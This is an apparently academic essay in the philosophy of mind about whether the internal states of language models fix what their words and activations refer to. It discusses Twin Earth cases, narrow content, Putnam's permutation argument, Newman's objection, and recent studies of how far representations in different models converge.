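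Critics think externalists themselves set a higher standard. Cappelen and Dever quote Kripke's condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on this requirement to answer Mandelkern and Linzen, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam imposed a similar one. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention need not be explicit, since young children use names successfully without any thoughts about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether language models have even an implicit intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer another route to reference in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. As Mandelkern and Linzen summarise it, models may not belong to our speech communities,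 but their words still refer because the models are causally sensitive to how intelligible their data is.

If the critics are right, both networks' words refer to nobody, and the pair doesn't support Determination. But that wouldn't show that internal states fix reference. The two networks are the same inside, so their internal states alone can't make a word refer to one woman in East and the other in West.

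Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only the printed words and set aside whether the model itself refers. To extend the argument to activations, we also have to assume that if a pattern of activations stands for Odile Marsh, it stands for the same woman as the name it leads the network to print. Burge's patient makes a similar step plausible for people, whose beliefs seem to inherit the content of the words they use. For networks it remains an assumption, though a natural one for a feature that researchers have labelled with a name.

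### Moving a copy

Suppose someone takes a copy of East's network to West, where it prints "Odile Marsh grew up in a lighthouse" for a local reader. If history fixes reference, the sentence is about East's Marsh, because the texts that shaped the weights trace back to her. The sentence is then true, although the reader will take it to be about West's Marsh and form a false belief. If current use fixes reference, the sentence is about West's Marsh, because everyone who now reads and relies on the output uses the name for her, and the sentence is false.

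The disagreement is sharpest if West's network is running on the next computer. The two networks have the same weights, users and prompts, and differ only in their past. On a history-based theory, the same sentence could appear on both screens and be true on only one. That sounds odd, but we sometimes let history matter in this way, as when we count a banknote as a forgery even if it matches a real one atom for atom.

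Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth, he would at first go on thinking about water and mistake XYZ for it. But many philosophers expect that after years of drinking and discussing XYZ, his "water" thoughts would come to be about XYZ without his noticing. Burge introduced this "slow switching" in 1988. It suggests that what a thought is about depends on both history and current use, with current use gradually outweighing history.

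It is less clear what could switch in a network whose weights no longer change. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, argues that a system with the right organisation but the wrong history can acquire content by interacting with its environment, learning from feedback, and settling into stable patterns of success and failure. A copy that West's engineers kept training with corrections from West's readers might acquire content in this way. A frozen copy doesn't learn anything, so only the practices around it could make its words come to refer to West's Marsh.

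Files also have messier histories than people do. Some storage systems keep only one copy of identical files. When East's network arrives in West, such a system could detect that it already has the same bits, discard the new copy, and point both file names to the old one. A history theorist would have to say whether that file now has two pasts, and there may be no definite answer. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly grant that a model trained on diverse text may belong to many speech communities, which could leave much of its reference indeterminate. They add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

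### Which contents the argument covers

The argument works best for proper names, because nothing about a name determines who it refers to. It also works for words like "water" and "gold", which speakers use for things they take to share a hidden nature, but only if those things do share one. Jade does not, since it turned out to be two different minerals. If some of the "water" on Earth had turned out to be XYZ, the English word would have covered both liquids, and Oscar and his counterpart could have been talking about the same thing.

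Burge's argument applies to any word that people use in deference to others, and his examples include sofas and contracts as well as diseases. The encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental* reports that Burge thinks his thought experiments extend to practically all thoughts we can express in natural language.

However, Burge's kind of case is harder to construct for a large language model than for a patient. If doctors and dictionaries used "arthritis" more broadly, they would also write different things about it. The patient can miss this because he has never looked the word up, but a model trained on a large part of a community's text has probably processed the dictionaries. It would end up with different weights, so the two models would no longer be internal duplicates. A small model with limited training data is more like the patient. SmartCredit, for example, might learn from a column labelled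 "default" without any text saying how many missed payments count as a default. For large models, the best examples are differences that don't affect what people write, like the childhood that West's Marsh lied about.

The reference of "here" and "now" depends on the surroundings. If two copies of a network run in London and Tokyo, both can print "It is raining here" when only one of them is right. This doesn't trouble internalists much, because "here" seems to have the same meaning in both cities, namely the place where someone uses it. It is less clear whether "now" has the same meaning for every copy. When a network prints "the current champion", this could mean the champion at the time of printing or the champion when people wrote the training text.

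The argument is weakest for logic and arithmetic. It needs something in the environment that can vary while the internal states stay the same, such as a chemical structure or the person to whom a name was first given. The word "and" does not refer to a substance with a hidden structure, and it is hard to imagine two communities that write exactly the same texts but mean different things by it. The number seven is also the same in every environment. However, the argument can still apply to some mathematical words, because people defer to their community about what those words mean. Suppose a pupil believes that 1 is a prime number. He is wrong by modern textbooks, but some mathematicians used to count 1 as prime. In a community that still did, a duplicate of the pupil might believe something true, even though the facts about numbers are the same.

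We could read the same logic gate as computing AND or OR without changing anything in its environment. So internal states may not fix logical content, even if Twin Earth arguments fail for logic.

### Where the machine ends

Jackson and Rey (1998), in *Mind and meaning*, describe narrow content as what individuals share if they are identical "from the skin in". A network has no skin, so we could count only its weights and activations as internal, or we could also include the memory of the current conversation, a database it searches, and the tools it can use.

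Adding a database often makes no difference. Suppose each network looks up Odile Marsh before it answers. If the two databases match character for character, the networks with their databases are still duplicates, and the argument still applies. If East's database contains "lighthouse" where West's contains "farm", the networks will compute different activations and print different sentences. They are then no longer duplicates, but this only means we need another pair.

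Tools that take measurements matter more because they can make the twins' internal states differ. Nobody in 1750 could tell H₂O from XYZ, but an agent with a modern laboratory could. Its counterpart's instruments would give different readings, and their internal states would differ from then on. So the more an agent can investigate, the fewer hidden differences a thought experiment can use. Some will always remain. If a dead novelist lied about where she grew up, no instrument can now show the truth if every witness is dead and every document repeats the lie. And on Putnam's view, the twins' words already referred to different liquids before anyone measured anything.

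It is better to fix the machine's boundary before asking what its states represent. For interpretability research, the natural choice is the weights and activations, since researchers inspect these. An internalist could eliminate every pair of identical machines with different content by extending the boundary to include the users, the people they learned from, and finally Odile Marsh herself, since no duplicate would then be about anybody else. But internalism loses its interest if it has to treat a novelist as part of the network.

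The best-known dispute about what belongs to the system concerns the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, endorse the common reply that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. They also think that understanding depends on how that system is embedded in the world. The common reply changes what might understand Chinese, but it doesn't explain what fixes the content of the symbols. If we put two identical rooms, with the same rules, in East and West, the same question would arise about each room as a whole.

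### How much depends on intuition

Putnam relies on our intuition that XYZ isn't water and doesn't prove it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call this intuition crucial to his entire argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls cases like Twin Earth "intuition pumps", and critics think this one is set up to produce the answer Putnam wanted. Some say "water" covers anything sufficiently like water, including XYZ.

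The philosopher Timothy Williamson has complained that thought experiments are coarse descriptions and that we often fill in the missing details from theories we already hold. In response, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* that we build simulated agents in simulated worlds instead. In their example, two virtual toddlers hear coyotes at night and each form a mental file for the unseen animals. The researcher can inspect both the files and the animals, so no details are missing. This would help with underdescribed cases, but two people could agree about every fact in the simulation and still disagree about what a toddler's file refers to, so someone would still have to judge. Oved and colleagues would rather stop asking whether two agents share a concept and describe only the individual files and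 their relations to the world.

The judgement about names is harder to reject than the one about water. If "Odile Marsh" referred to whoever best fits what people write about her, it might refer to East's Marsh even when people in West use it, since East's Marsh grew up in a lighthouse and West's didn't, and so East's might fit the texts better. Few people would accept that when people in West talk about the woman who lives down the road and signs their books, they are really talking about a stranger in East.

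We make the same judgement in ordinary cases. If a company installs the same model in two hospitals, each with its own Dr Novak, and a nurse in each types "Dr Novak is on call tonight" and has the model repeat it, most of us would say that the two outputs are about different doctors. The story of East and West is still far-fetched because two whole libraries match by coincidence. This doesn't weaken the argument for Determination, which only requires that such a pair be possible. But it matters for Recovery, because a network trained on millions of texts has almost certainly learned from only one library, and an investigator may know which.

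The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal among the internalists who reject the externalist verdicts. Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted on the basis of concepts like *witch* and *phlogiston*, which they wrongly took to stand for real kinds. These concepts stand for nothing, so the environment can't have supplied their content. Since people reason in the same way whether or not the kind exists, he suspects that the content that explains their reasoning is narrow even when the kind exists. He also doubts that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. In his view, someone who thinks that arthritis can occur in the thigh has a different concept and wrongly associates it with the word.

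Segal's point about phlogiston shows that some concepts must get their content without a matching kind, but not that they get it independently of everything outside the thinker, since the chemists who talked about phlogiston also learned the word from each other. His treatment of arthritis also has a problem. The patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, which suggests that he meant all along to be talking about the same disease as the doctor.

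Searle defended internalism differently. *Where After All Are the Meanings?*, which sides with him against Putnam, explains that he relies on "self-referentiality". Roughly, Oscar's thought refers to his own experience, and water is whatever has the same structure as the stuff that causes *that* experience. Oscar and his counterpart share this way of picking out a liquid, but it picks out a different liquid for each of them. An externalist can accept most of this. If the shared content picks out a particular liquid only in combination with the thinker's surroundings, then internal states alone don't determine reference, and the dispute is about whether to call the shared part "content".

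### Narrow content

Many philosophers accept that ordinary content is wide and add that internal duplicates share a second, narrow content. One reason is that Oscar and his counterpart behave in the same way, so it would be good to have a single explanation for both. Another comes from Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, who grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. His two beliefs contradict each other in wide content, but he isn't irrational, and we can explain why if the beliefs have different narrow contents.

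According to one proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Stephen White (1982) and Fodor (1987), narrow content is a function from environments to wide contents. The network's state when it prints "Odile Marsh grew up in a lighthouse" would then have the following content in each of three environments. The third is another community with the same texts, in which a journalist made Marsh up.

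| Environment | Where the name comes from | Wide content of the state | True there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | A woman who grew up in a lighthouse | That this woman grew up in a lighthouse | Yes |
| West | Another woman, who grew up on a farm | That this other woman grew up in a lighthouse | No |
| Third community | A journalist's invention | About no real person | No, or neither true nor false |

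The narrow content is the function that pairs every possible environment with a wide content. An environment has to include history as well as present surroundings, because otherwise the function couldn't distinguish a network trained in West from one just brought there. White handles this by making the function depend on both the setting in which a system acquired a state and the setting in which the state now occurs.

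One objection is that such a function isn't content, because unlike wide content, it has no truth condition on its own. Defenders can reply by using the last column instead, which records whether the state is true or false in each environment. In a full grid, with a row for each environment that could fix the wide content and a column for each way the facts could be, these truth values would lie along the diagonal, so philosophers call the result a *diagonal proposition*, a term from Robert Stalnaker. It has a truth condition, and internal duplicates share it.

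Ned Block proposed in 1986 that narrow content depends on *conceptual role*, the part a state plays in reasoning and decisions. The role of "and", for example, includes leading from two sentences to their conjunction and back. On this view, identical networks have the same narrow content because all their transitions match. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies to language models, because a model's inferential patterns don't resemble the processing the theory describes.

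A more intuitive option is to treat narrow content as a description. The narrow content of Oscar's "water" might be "the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here", and that of the network's "Odile Marsh" might be "the person whom people around here call by that name". The words "around here" let the same description pick out different things in different places. But the other words in the description may also have wide content. Oscar's duplicate could live in a place where people use "liquid" for a very fine powder. We could replace "liquid" with a description too, but the new description would probably contain more words with the same problem.

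Chalmers has developed a related but more careful idea. He asks which *scenarios* a thought endorses, instead of giving a description. A scenario is a complete way the world could be, for all we can tell without experience. If we suppose that the lakes turned out to contain XYZ, we should conclude that water is XYZ. So Oscar's thought that the lakes contain water endorses both that scenario and the ordinary one, and his counterpart's thought endorses exactly the same scenarios. Chalmers also suggests narrow content as one option for interpreting AI systems.

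His method requires a thinker who can draw conclusions from a supposition, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to SmartCredit. Dennett's 1982 proposal doesn't require such a thinker. He treats the environments that a system is ideally suited to as showing how the world is from its point of view. SmartCredit would do best in an environment where late payments and low income predict default in exactly the proportions its weights imply. But this gives an outlook for the whole network and no content for any particular activation. The proposal also attributes too much to some systems. A baby that jerks its hand away from a flame is well suited to a world in which heat damages skin, but it needn't believe that heat damages skin.

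### Objections to narrow content

Fodor noted that narrow content, if it is a function from environments to wide contents, cannot be put into words. English sentences have wide content, so none of them is synonymous with it. The table above covers only three environments and describes them in our own wide vocabulary. Chalmers responds by describing scenarios only in neutral terms, for which nobody could construct a Twin Earth case, but critics doubt that there are enough such terms. A more modest answer is to treat narrowness as a matter of degree. "The liquid that people call 'water'" is narrower than "H₂O", because a duplicate of Oscar would fail to think about it only in much stranger surroundings. This approach seems sufficient for most practical purposes, even if we never find a description that every possible duplicate shares.

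Conceptual role faces the problem of *holism*. If every inference that involves a state contributes to its role, then a change anywhere in the system changes nearly every content. One more step of training usually alters most of a network's weights slightly, so on the strictest version of the view, the network would keep almost none of its contents. Defenders could say that only some inferences count, but then they need a principle for choosing them. Or they could require only that the contents be similar, and *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* mentions that some philosophers already think communication requires no more than that. This seems the better answer for networks, because nobody has sorted their inferences into those that define a concept and those that merely use it. Block leaves open whether conceptual role is a kind of content or only helps to determine it.

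By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. This doesn't refute Chalmers's version of narrow content, which has a different motivation.

The most sustained attack on narrow content is Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content* (2018). They imagine a man whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. He thinks "Kit is human" twice at the same moment, once in each half of his brain. One thought is about a person on his left, and the other is about a wax figure on his right. The two thoughts match in every internal respect, so they must have the same narrow content, but one is true and the other false. We can't explain the difference by saying that different people had the thoughts, as we might when two people both think "I am in room 250", because the same man has both thoughts at the same time.

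Networks could produce such cases routinely. Servers often process several prompts together, so one network could receive the same question about Odile Marsh from a reader in East and a reader in West at the same moment and compute two matching patterns of activations. If current use fixes reference, one pattern would lead to a true answer and the other to a false one.

Some critics reply that the two halves of the man's brain are two thinkers, and one could similarly treat each conversation as a separate system. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne give further examples meant to block this reply. Chalmers suggests that a thought's content might depend on internal facts that include *which* particular thought it is, a view he calls "internalist enough to be interesting". This view would allow the two patterns to differ in content, but it would no longer guarantee that duplicates share all their contents,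 which was the point of narrow content.

Block and Stalnaker raise a problem about what has to stay the same from one row of the table to the next. If only the activations have to match, the table should include a community that writes all the same texts but in whose language "Odile Marsh grew up in a lighthouse" means that dogs have fur. The table would then count the network's state as true wherever such a community has furry dogs, which has nothing to do with novelists. If the wide content has to match as well, West drops out of the table. If the narrow content has to match, we need to know that content before we can use the table to work it out. An internalist's most promising reply is to deny that such a community is possible, on the grounds that the relations among so many sentences rule out such a different interpretation.

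## Whether internal structure alone can fix content

An internalist can hope that the many relations among a network's states form a pattern that fits only one part of the world. A street map without names still fits only one city, because no other city's streets meet in the same pattern. The network's states would then be about that part of the world because of how they are arranged, regardless of history or users. The internalist relies on this hope in replying to Block and Stalnaker that no community could write all of our texts and mean furry dogs by the sentence about the lighthouse.

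### Three cities

Suppose a network has three internal states, *a*, *b* and *c*, each a point in activation space. The distance from *a* to *b* is 11.0, from *a* to *c* 13.4, and from *b* to *c* 20.1. We want to know which state stands for Paris, which for Rome and which for Oslo. Paris is about 1,100 km from Rome and 1,340 km from Oslo, and Rome is about 2,010 km from Oslo. There are six ways to pair the states with the cities, and each implies different distances between the states.

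| *a*, *b*, *c* stand for | City distance for *a*–*b* | For *a*–*c* | For *b*–*c* | Same proportions as 11.0, 13.4, 20.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Rome, Oslo | 1,100 | 1,340 | 2,010 | Yes |
| Paris, Oslo, Rome | 1,340 | 1,100 | 2,010 | No |
| Rome, Paris, Oslo | 1,100 | 2,010 | 1,340 | No |
| Rome, Oslo, Paris | 2,010 | 1,100 | 1,340 | No |
| Oslo, Paris, Rome | 1,340 | 2,010 | 1,100 | No |
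| Oslo, Rome, Paris | 2,010 | 1,340 | 1,100 | No |

If distances between states have to be proportional to distances between cities, only one matching remains, because all three distances differ. If two were equal, two matchings would remain, and if all three were equal, all six would. In general, the number of remaining matchings is the number of ways to rearrange the cities without changing any distance. A large, irregular domain probably has no such rearrangement except leaving every city in place. But a network's distances are only approximate, so rearrangements that nearly preserve the distances can also be hard to rule out.

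The example makes two assumptions. The first is that the candidates are Paris, Rome and Oslo, although three farms 1.1, 1.34 and 2.01 km apart would fit the states just as well. The second is that distance between states corresponds to distance between cities and not to some other relation. Putnam and the mathematician Max Newman both showed how much depends on assumptions of the second kind.

### The permutation argument

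Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment changes the environment but keeps the thinker the same. His argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) keeps both the same and changes only the interpretation.

An interpretation *I* of a language starts from a domain, the collection of all the things the language can talk about. It assigns each name *c* an object *I*(*c*). It also assigns each predicate *R*, such as "is north of", the set *I*(*R*) of things or ordered pairs of things that the predicate is true of. Now take a bijection π of the domain, a rule that sends every object to an object so that no two go to the same one and every object gets reached. We can use it to build a second interpretation, *J*:

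- For each name *c*, *J*(*c*) = π(*I*(*c*)).
- For each predicate *R*, *J*(*R*) contains (π(*x*), π(*y*)) exactly when *I*(*R*) contains (*x*, *y*), and similarly for predicates with any other number of places.

Every sentence has the same truth value under *J* as under *I*. By definition, a simple sentence such as "*c* is north of *d*" is true under *J* if the pair (π(*I*(*c*)), π(*I*(*d*))) is in *J*(*R*). Because π never sends two objects to the same place, this happens exactly when (*I*(*c*), *I*(*d*)) is in *I*(*R*), which is when the sentence is true under *I*. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. A sentence such as "everything is *F*" keeps its truth value because π reaches every object. If *I*(*F*) contains everything, so does *J*(*F*), and if *I*(*F*) leaves out some object *x*, *J*(*F*) leaves out π(*x*).

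Suppose π swaps Paris with Oslo and leaves everything else unchanged. Under *J*, "Paris" refers to Oslo, and "is the capital of" is true of Oslo and France, so "Paris is the capital of France" is still true. Putnam also applied the method to every possible world at once, so that sentences keep their truth conditions even when their words change reference. In his example, "cat" comes to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees, but "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

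As with the voltage gates, several interpretations fit one system equally well. But in the permutation argument, the internalist has more information than a record of voltages. Even if we knew every sentence a network would print and which of those sentences were true, we couldn't work out from that alone what its names refer to. The argument shows that if the word "Paris" refers to Paris, something besides the pattern of true sentences must determine that. It doesn't make it likely that anyone's word "Paris" refers to Oslo.

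### Newman's objection to Russell

Newman had made a closely related point in 1928 about Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Russell held that our experiences tell us only about the structure of the physical world. On his view, we know that the relations among physical things have the same pattern as the relations among our experiences, but we don't know what the physical relations are.

Newman replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing. Given any collection of experiences with a relation *R* among them, and any collection of exactly as many physical things, we can pair the experiences with the things one to one in any way. We can then define a relation *S* that holds between two physical things exactly when *R* holds between the experiences paired with them, so *S* has the same pattern as *R*. If every set of pairs counts as a relation, any collection of the right size has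 any structure we like, and we learn from Russell's claim only how many things there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

The same trick works for the five matchings that failed in the table. The last row pairs *a* with Oslo, *b* with Rome and *c* with Paris. We can define the "swapped distance" between two cities as the ordinary distance there would be between them if Paris and Oslo changed places. The swapped distance is then 1,100 km between Oslo and Rome, 1,340 km between Oslo and Paris, and 2,010 km between Rome and Paris. By this measure, the last row fits perfectly and the first row fails. We could match 500 states to 500 teaspoons in the same way, by defining a suitable relation between the teaspoons.

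### What entitles us to hold distance fixed

The natural objection is that swapped distance is not a real relation, or at least not one that a sensible interpretation would use. The philosopher David Lewis developed this objection into a theory in two 1980s papers, *New Work for a Theory of Universals* and *Putnam's Paradox*. He held that some properties and relations are more *natural* than others. Sharing an electric charge makes things really resemble one another, but sharing the property of being either a teaspoon or born on a Tuesday does not. On his view, when two interpretations fit a speaker's use of words equally well, the better one assigns the words more natural properties and relations, so an interpretation that uses ordinary distance is better than one that uses swapped distance.

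For Lewis, naturalness belongs to the world and doesn't depend on our vocabulary, so swapped distance isn't unnatural just because we defined it in terms of distance. If we had started with swapped distance, we would have to define ordinary distance by swapping Paris and Oslo, but ordinary distance would still be more natural. How long a train needs to get from Paris to Rome depends on the distance between them, and no law of physics uses swapped distance.

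Others appeal to causes. On their view, "Paris" refers to Paris rather than Oslo because the causal chain that led to our use of the name began with Paris.

Putnam answered that such proposals are "just more theory". Suppose we add to our beliefs the sentence "a name refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it". The permutation applies to this sentence too. Under *J*, the words "causal relation" stand for the image of causation under π, so the sentence is still true. The same happens if we add sentences about which properties are natural.

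Lewis thought this reply missed the point, and I think he was right. The proposal requires names and things to stand in the causal relation itself, rather than requiring our *theory* of reference to come out true. If a landlord lets rooms only to non-smokers, a smoker doesn't qualify by reinterpreting "smoker" to exclude himself. Putnam can still ask why reference should follow causation or naturalness rather than one of their permuted images, and Lewis has no deeper answer. But any account of what makes words refer has to stop at some fact, and that doesn't show the fact is only a piece of theory.

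Neither reply shows that internal structure alone fixes content, as the street map example seemed to. Causal chains to Paris run outside the network, so anyone who relies on them has given up the claim that structure alone is enough. Naturalness is harder to classify as internal or external. It isn't in the weights, but it doesn't vary with a network's history or users either, so an internalist could accept it and still hold that internally identical networks share all their content.

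Naturalness doesn't help, though, when two candidates are equally natural. The networks in East and West have the same structure, so on any theory that relies only on structure and naturalness, their "Odile Marsh" states must represent the same woman, or no one. If they represent a woman, she is presumably East's Marsh, which is as hard to accept as it was on the view that a name refers to whoever best fits the texts.

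### Matching one network with another

Since 2024, researchers have been testing how far relations like distance can fix content in real networks. Much of this work stems from the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that year. They suggested that as networks grow and learn from more data, their internal states converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the data is text, pictures or something else.

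Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 captioned pictures on Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others nearest to it in a vision model's activation space. They then found the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's activation space and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with one pair of models and found an overlap of 13.5%, where chance would give about 1%.

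Computing an overlap measure requires knowing which caption goes with which picture. Two studies from 2025 tried to do without this pairing. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied *encoders*, networks that turn each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, with similar texts getting nearby embeddings. Two encoders usually give the same text quite different embeddings. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between them, vec2vec, on a million embeddings from each encoder, using separate sets of passages so that no text appeared in both.

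Because vec2vec had no examples of correct translations to learn from, it was trained to meet other conditions. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so. An embedding translated into the other space and back should return nearly unchanged. And translation should preserve the similarity between any two embeddings.

Jha and colleagues then tested vec2vec on new passages in batches of 8,192. When the two encoders were built on different base networks, the translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the batch in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. Accuracy was 1% to 60% on patient records, which are unlike the training passages, and 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs with unrelated encoders reached 80% accuracy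 within a fixed training budget, and the main results come from the best of several runs.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did with pictures and words almost exactly what we did with the three cities. For each of ten categories, such as cat, dog and airplane, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures. Separately, they averaged a language model's embeddings of several phrases about the category. Ten points in each space allow 3,628,800 matchings. Schnaus and colleagues looked for the matching π that minimises the sum, over all pairs of categories *i* and *j*, of

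(*X*(*i*, *j*) − *Y*(π(*i*), π(*j*)))²

where *X* gives distances between the picture points and *Y* distances between the word points. With a suitable language model, the vision model DINOv2 matched 80% of the categories correctly on one set of images and 100% on another. Guessing would get 10%. Only the best possible matching was any use. Algorithms that settled for a fairly good one often did little better than chance.

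Larger sets of categories were harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues found accurate matches for some sets of up to about 40 categories, but they had chosen those sets by checking where the distances agreed under the correct pairing, which someone without the answers couldn't have done. They also mention symmetry as an obstacle, which is the problem of the equidistant cities, and they point out that a concept like freedom of speech may have no counterpart among pictures.

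Some of the agreement didn't come from learning. When Schnaus and colleagues scrambled the correct pairing step by step, the similarity between the two spaces fell. The same happened when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or with the raw pixels, though the similarity was lower overall. For example, pictures of different animals often share a green background, which puts them closer to one another than to pictures of aircraft even before any learning.

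### How much structure networks share

Later work has narrowed the Platonic hypothesis considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on similarity by chance. Networks with more units per layer get higher scores on many measures even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best score. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of the inputs, recomputed the score, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

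After this correction, the convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare whole spaces. Networks still matched in which items are near which, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. So distance, the relation we held fixed in the example, is not the one on which networks match best.

Knowing which states are nearest to each other is sometimes enough to match them to a given set of cities. Among Paris, Rome and Oslo, Paris and Rome are each other's nearest neighbour, and Oslo's nearest neighbour is Paris, so only one of the six possible matchings fits. But a great many other sets of three places have the same arrangement of neighbours, so it narrows down which three places the states stand for even less than distances do.

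Koepke and colleagues argue that the surviving agreement is also coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the vision model and the language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in collections that large. With more to choose from, a vision model might find cars photographed in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so the two lists have little in common. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so the gap isn't just due to captions leaving things out.

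Koepke and colleagues also say that the blind matching of pictures and words worked in restricted settings but doesn't scale to realistic data. Their experiments mostly test neighbour overlap rather than blind matching, but the results make it less likely that anyone could use distances to match pictures with words across thousands of fine-grained categories.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes organising such findings by describing what two models share as the set of alignment criteria they jointly satisfy. This seems better than asking only whether models converge. It also makes clear that the researcher chooses which relations to compare.

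### What a successful match shows

The successful matches are evidence that an internalist needn't worry much about symmetries like that of the equidistant cities. If swapping cats and aircraft left the structure of the text space unchanged, no algorithm could tell which point in the other space corresponded to cats. So these spaces can't have many symmetries, at least at a coarse level.

These experiments are weaker evidence about Newman's objection, because the experimenters chose the relation in advance. Vec2vec had to preserve similarities between pairs of embeddings, and when Jha and colleagues dropped this condition for one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 91% to zero. It also fell to zero when they dropped the round-trip condition. The choice of similarity is reasonable, since both encoders are built so that nearby points mean similar things. But the world isn't already divided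 into points with a built-in measure of similarity. Oslo is closer to Paris than to Rome in kilometres, but it might be closer to Rome in population or in the price of coffee, and somebody has to choose which of these measures the network's distances should match.

The experimenters also supplied the second space, and they already knew how to read it. Schnaus and colleagues fed the word "cat" to the language model, so they knew which point belonged to it and could give the same label to the matching point in the other space. Jha and colleagues imagine a thief who has stolen embeddings from an unknown encoder. The thief translates them into the space of a known encoder, then uses an existing method to turn that encoder's embeddings back into text. For some pairs of encoders, the resulting text revealed something about as many as 80% of the 50 test emails, as judged by a language model. If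 the thief could read neither space, even a perfect translation between them would not reveal what the emails said.

This is strong evidence against Recovery, the claim that inspecting a system's internals can't reveal its content. The thief knows little about the hidden documents except that they are English texts, but can still learn what many of them discuss. As in the cashier and watermark cases, a little background knowledge helps a great deal.

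Alignment between models doesn't count against Determination. The networks in East and West would pass any alignment test perfectly, but if externalists are right, their "Odile Marsh" states are about different women. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also objects that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis may show only that models with a lot of training data end up organising it in similar ways. That similarity would not settle what the models' states are about.

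### Correspondences that a model exploits

Few philosophers who think structure matters believe it is enough to fix content. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. It has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts, so Bender and Koller concluded that it doesn't understand the word, and neither does a language model that has only processed text. Anders Søgaard replied that the relations among such a system's states may resemble those among things in the world, and that this could connect the states to those things.

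Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Newman that correspondences are too easy to find for a correspondence alone to make anything a representation. But he thinks that one could give a model's states real-world content if the model *exploits* it, and he sets two conditions for this:

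- Later processing has to respond to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain reacts to the difference.
- The system's success at its task has to depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances in a frog's neural activity might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but asteroids have nothing to do with how well the frog catches flies.

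The usual example is a rat's *place cells*, neurons that each fire most when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to fire together, and according to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find short cuts. Even here, structure alone doesn't determine what the cells represent. Each cell is paired with a particular spot because the rat's being there makes the cell fire, which is a causal link to the world.

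There is some evidence that language models meet the condition about processing. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who asked models for the capital of Poland. Certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same vector when a model was about to print "China", the model could print "Beijing" instead. Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, but the experiment still suggests that the offset between a country's vector and its capital's can affect what the model does.

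The condition about success is harder to test, because a second correspondence is usually available. Activations for colour words are arranged a little like the colours themselves, and those for place names a little like a map. But people's use of colour words also mirrors the colours, so the model might be exploiting only a correspondence with patterns of word use. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to match more closely the real pairs of countries and capitals, then adjusting them to match more closely the words that most often occur together, and seeing which change improves performance more. The two adjustments would probably differ for Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

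To run the experiment, we have to decide what counts as better performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still prints "Warsaw" gives a false answer, but it correctly predicts what most people would write. Williams thinks training decides which standard applies. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in existing texts, so its task is to produce probable text. Many models then get further training that favours the kind of answer human raters prefer. Williams argues that if the raters reject answers for being false, the model acquires the task of giving true ones.

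I doubt that the two stages differ as much as this. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will also prefer "Warsaw", so truth affects that stage only through what raters believe. It affects pretraining in a similar way, since people write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland largely because they believe it, and they believe it because it's true. Williams can fairly reply that much of what people write isn't an attempt to state facts, whereas raters are often told to reward honesty, but that would make the difference one of degree.

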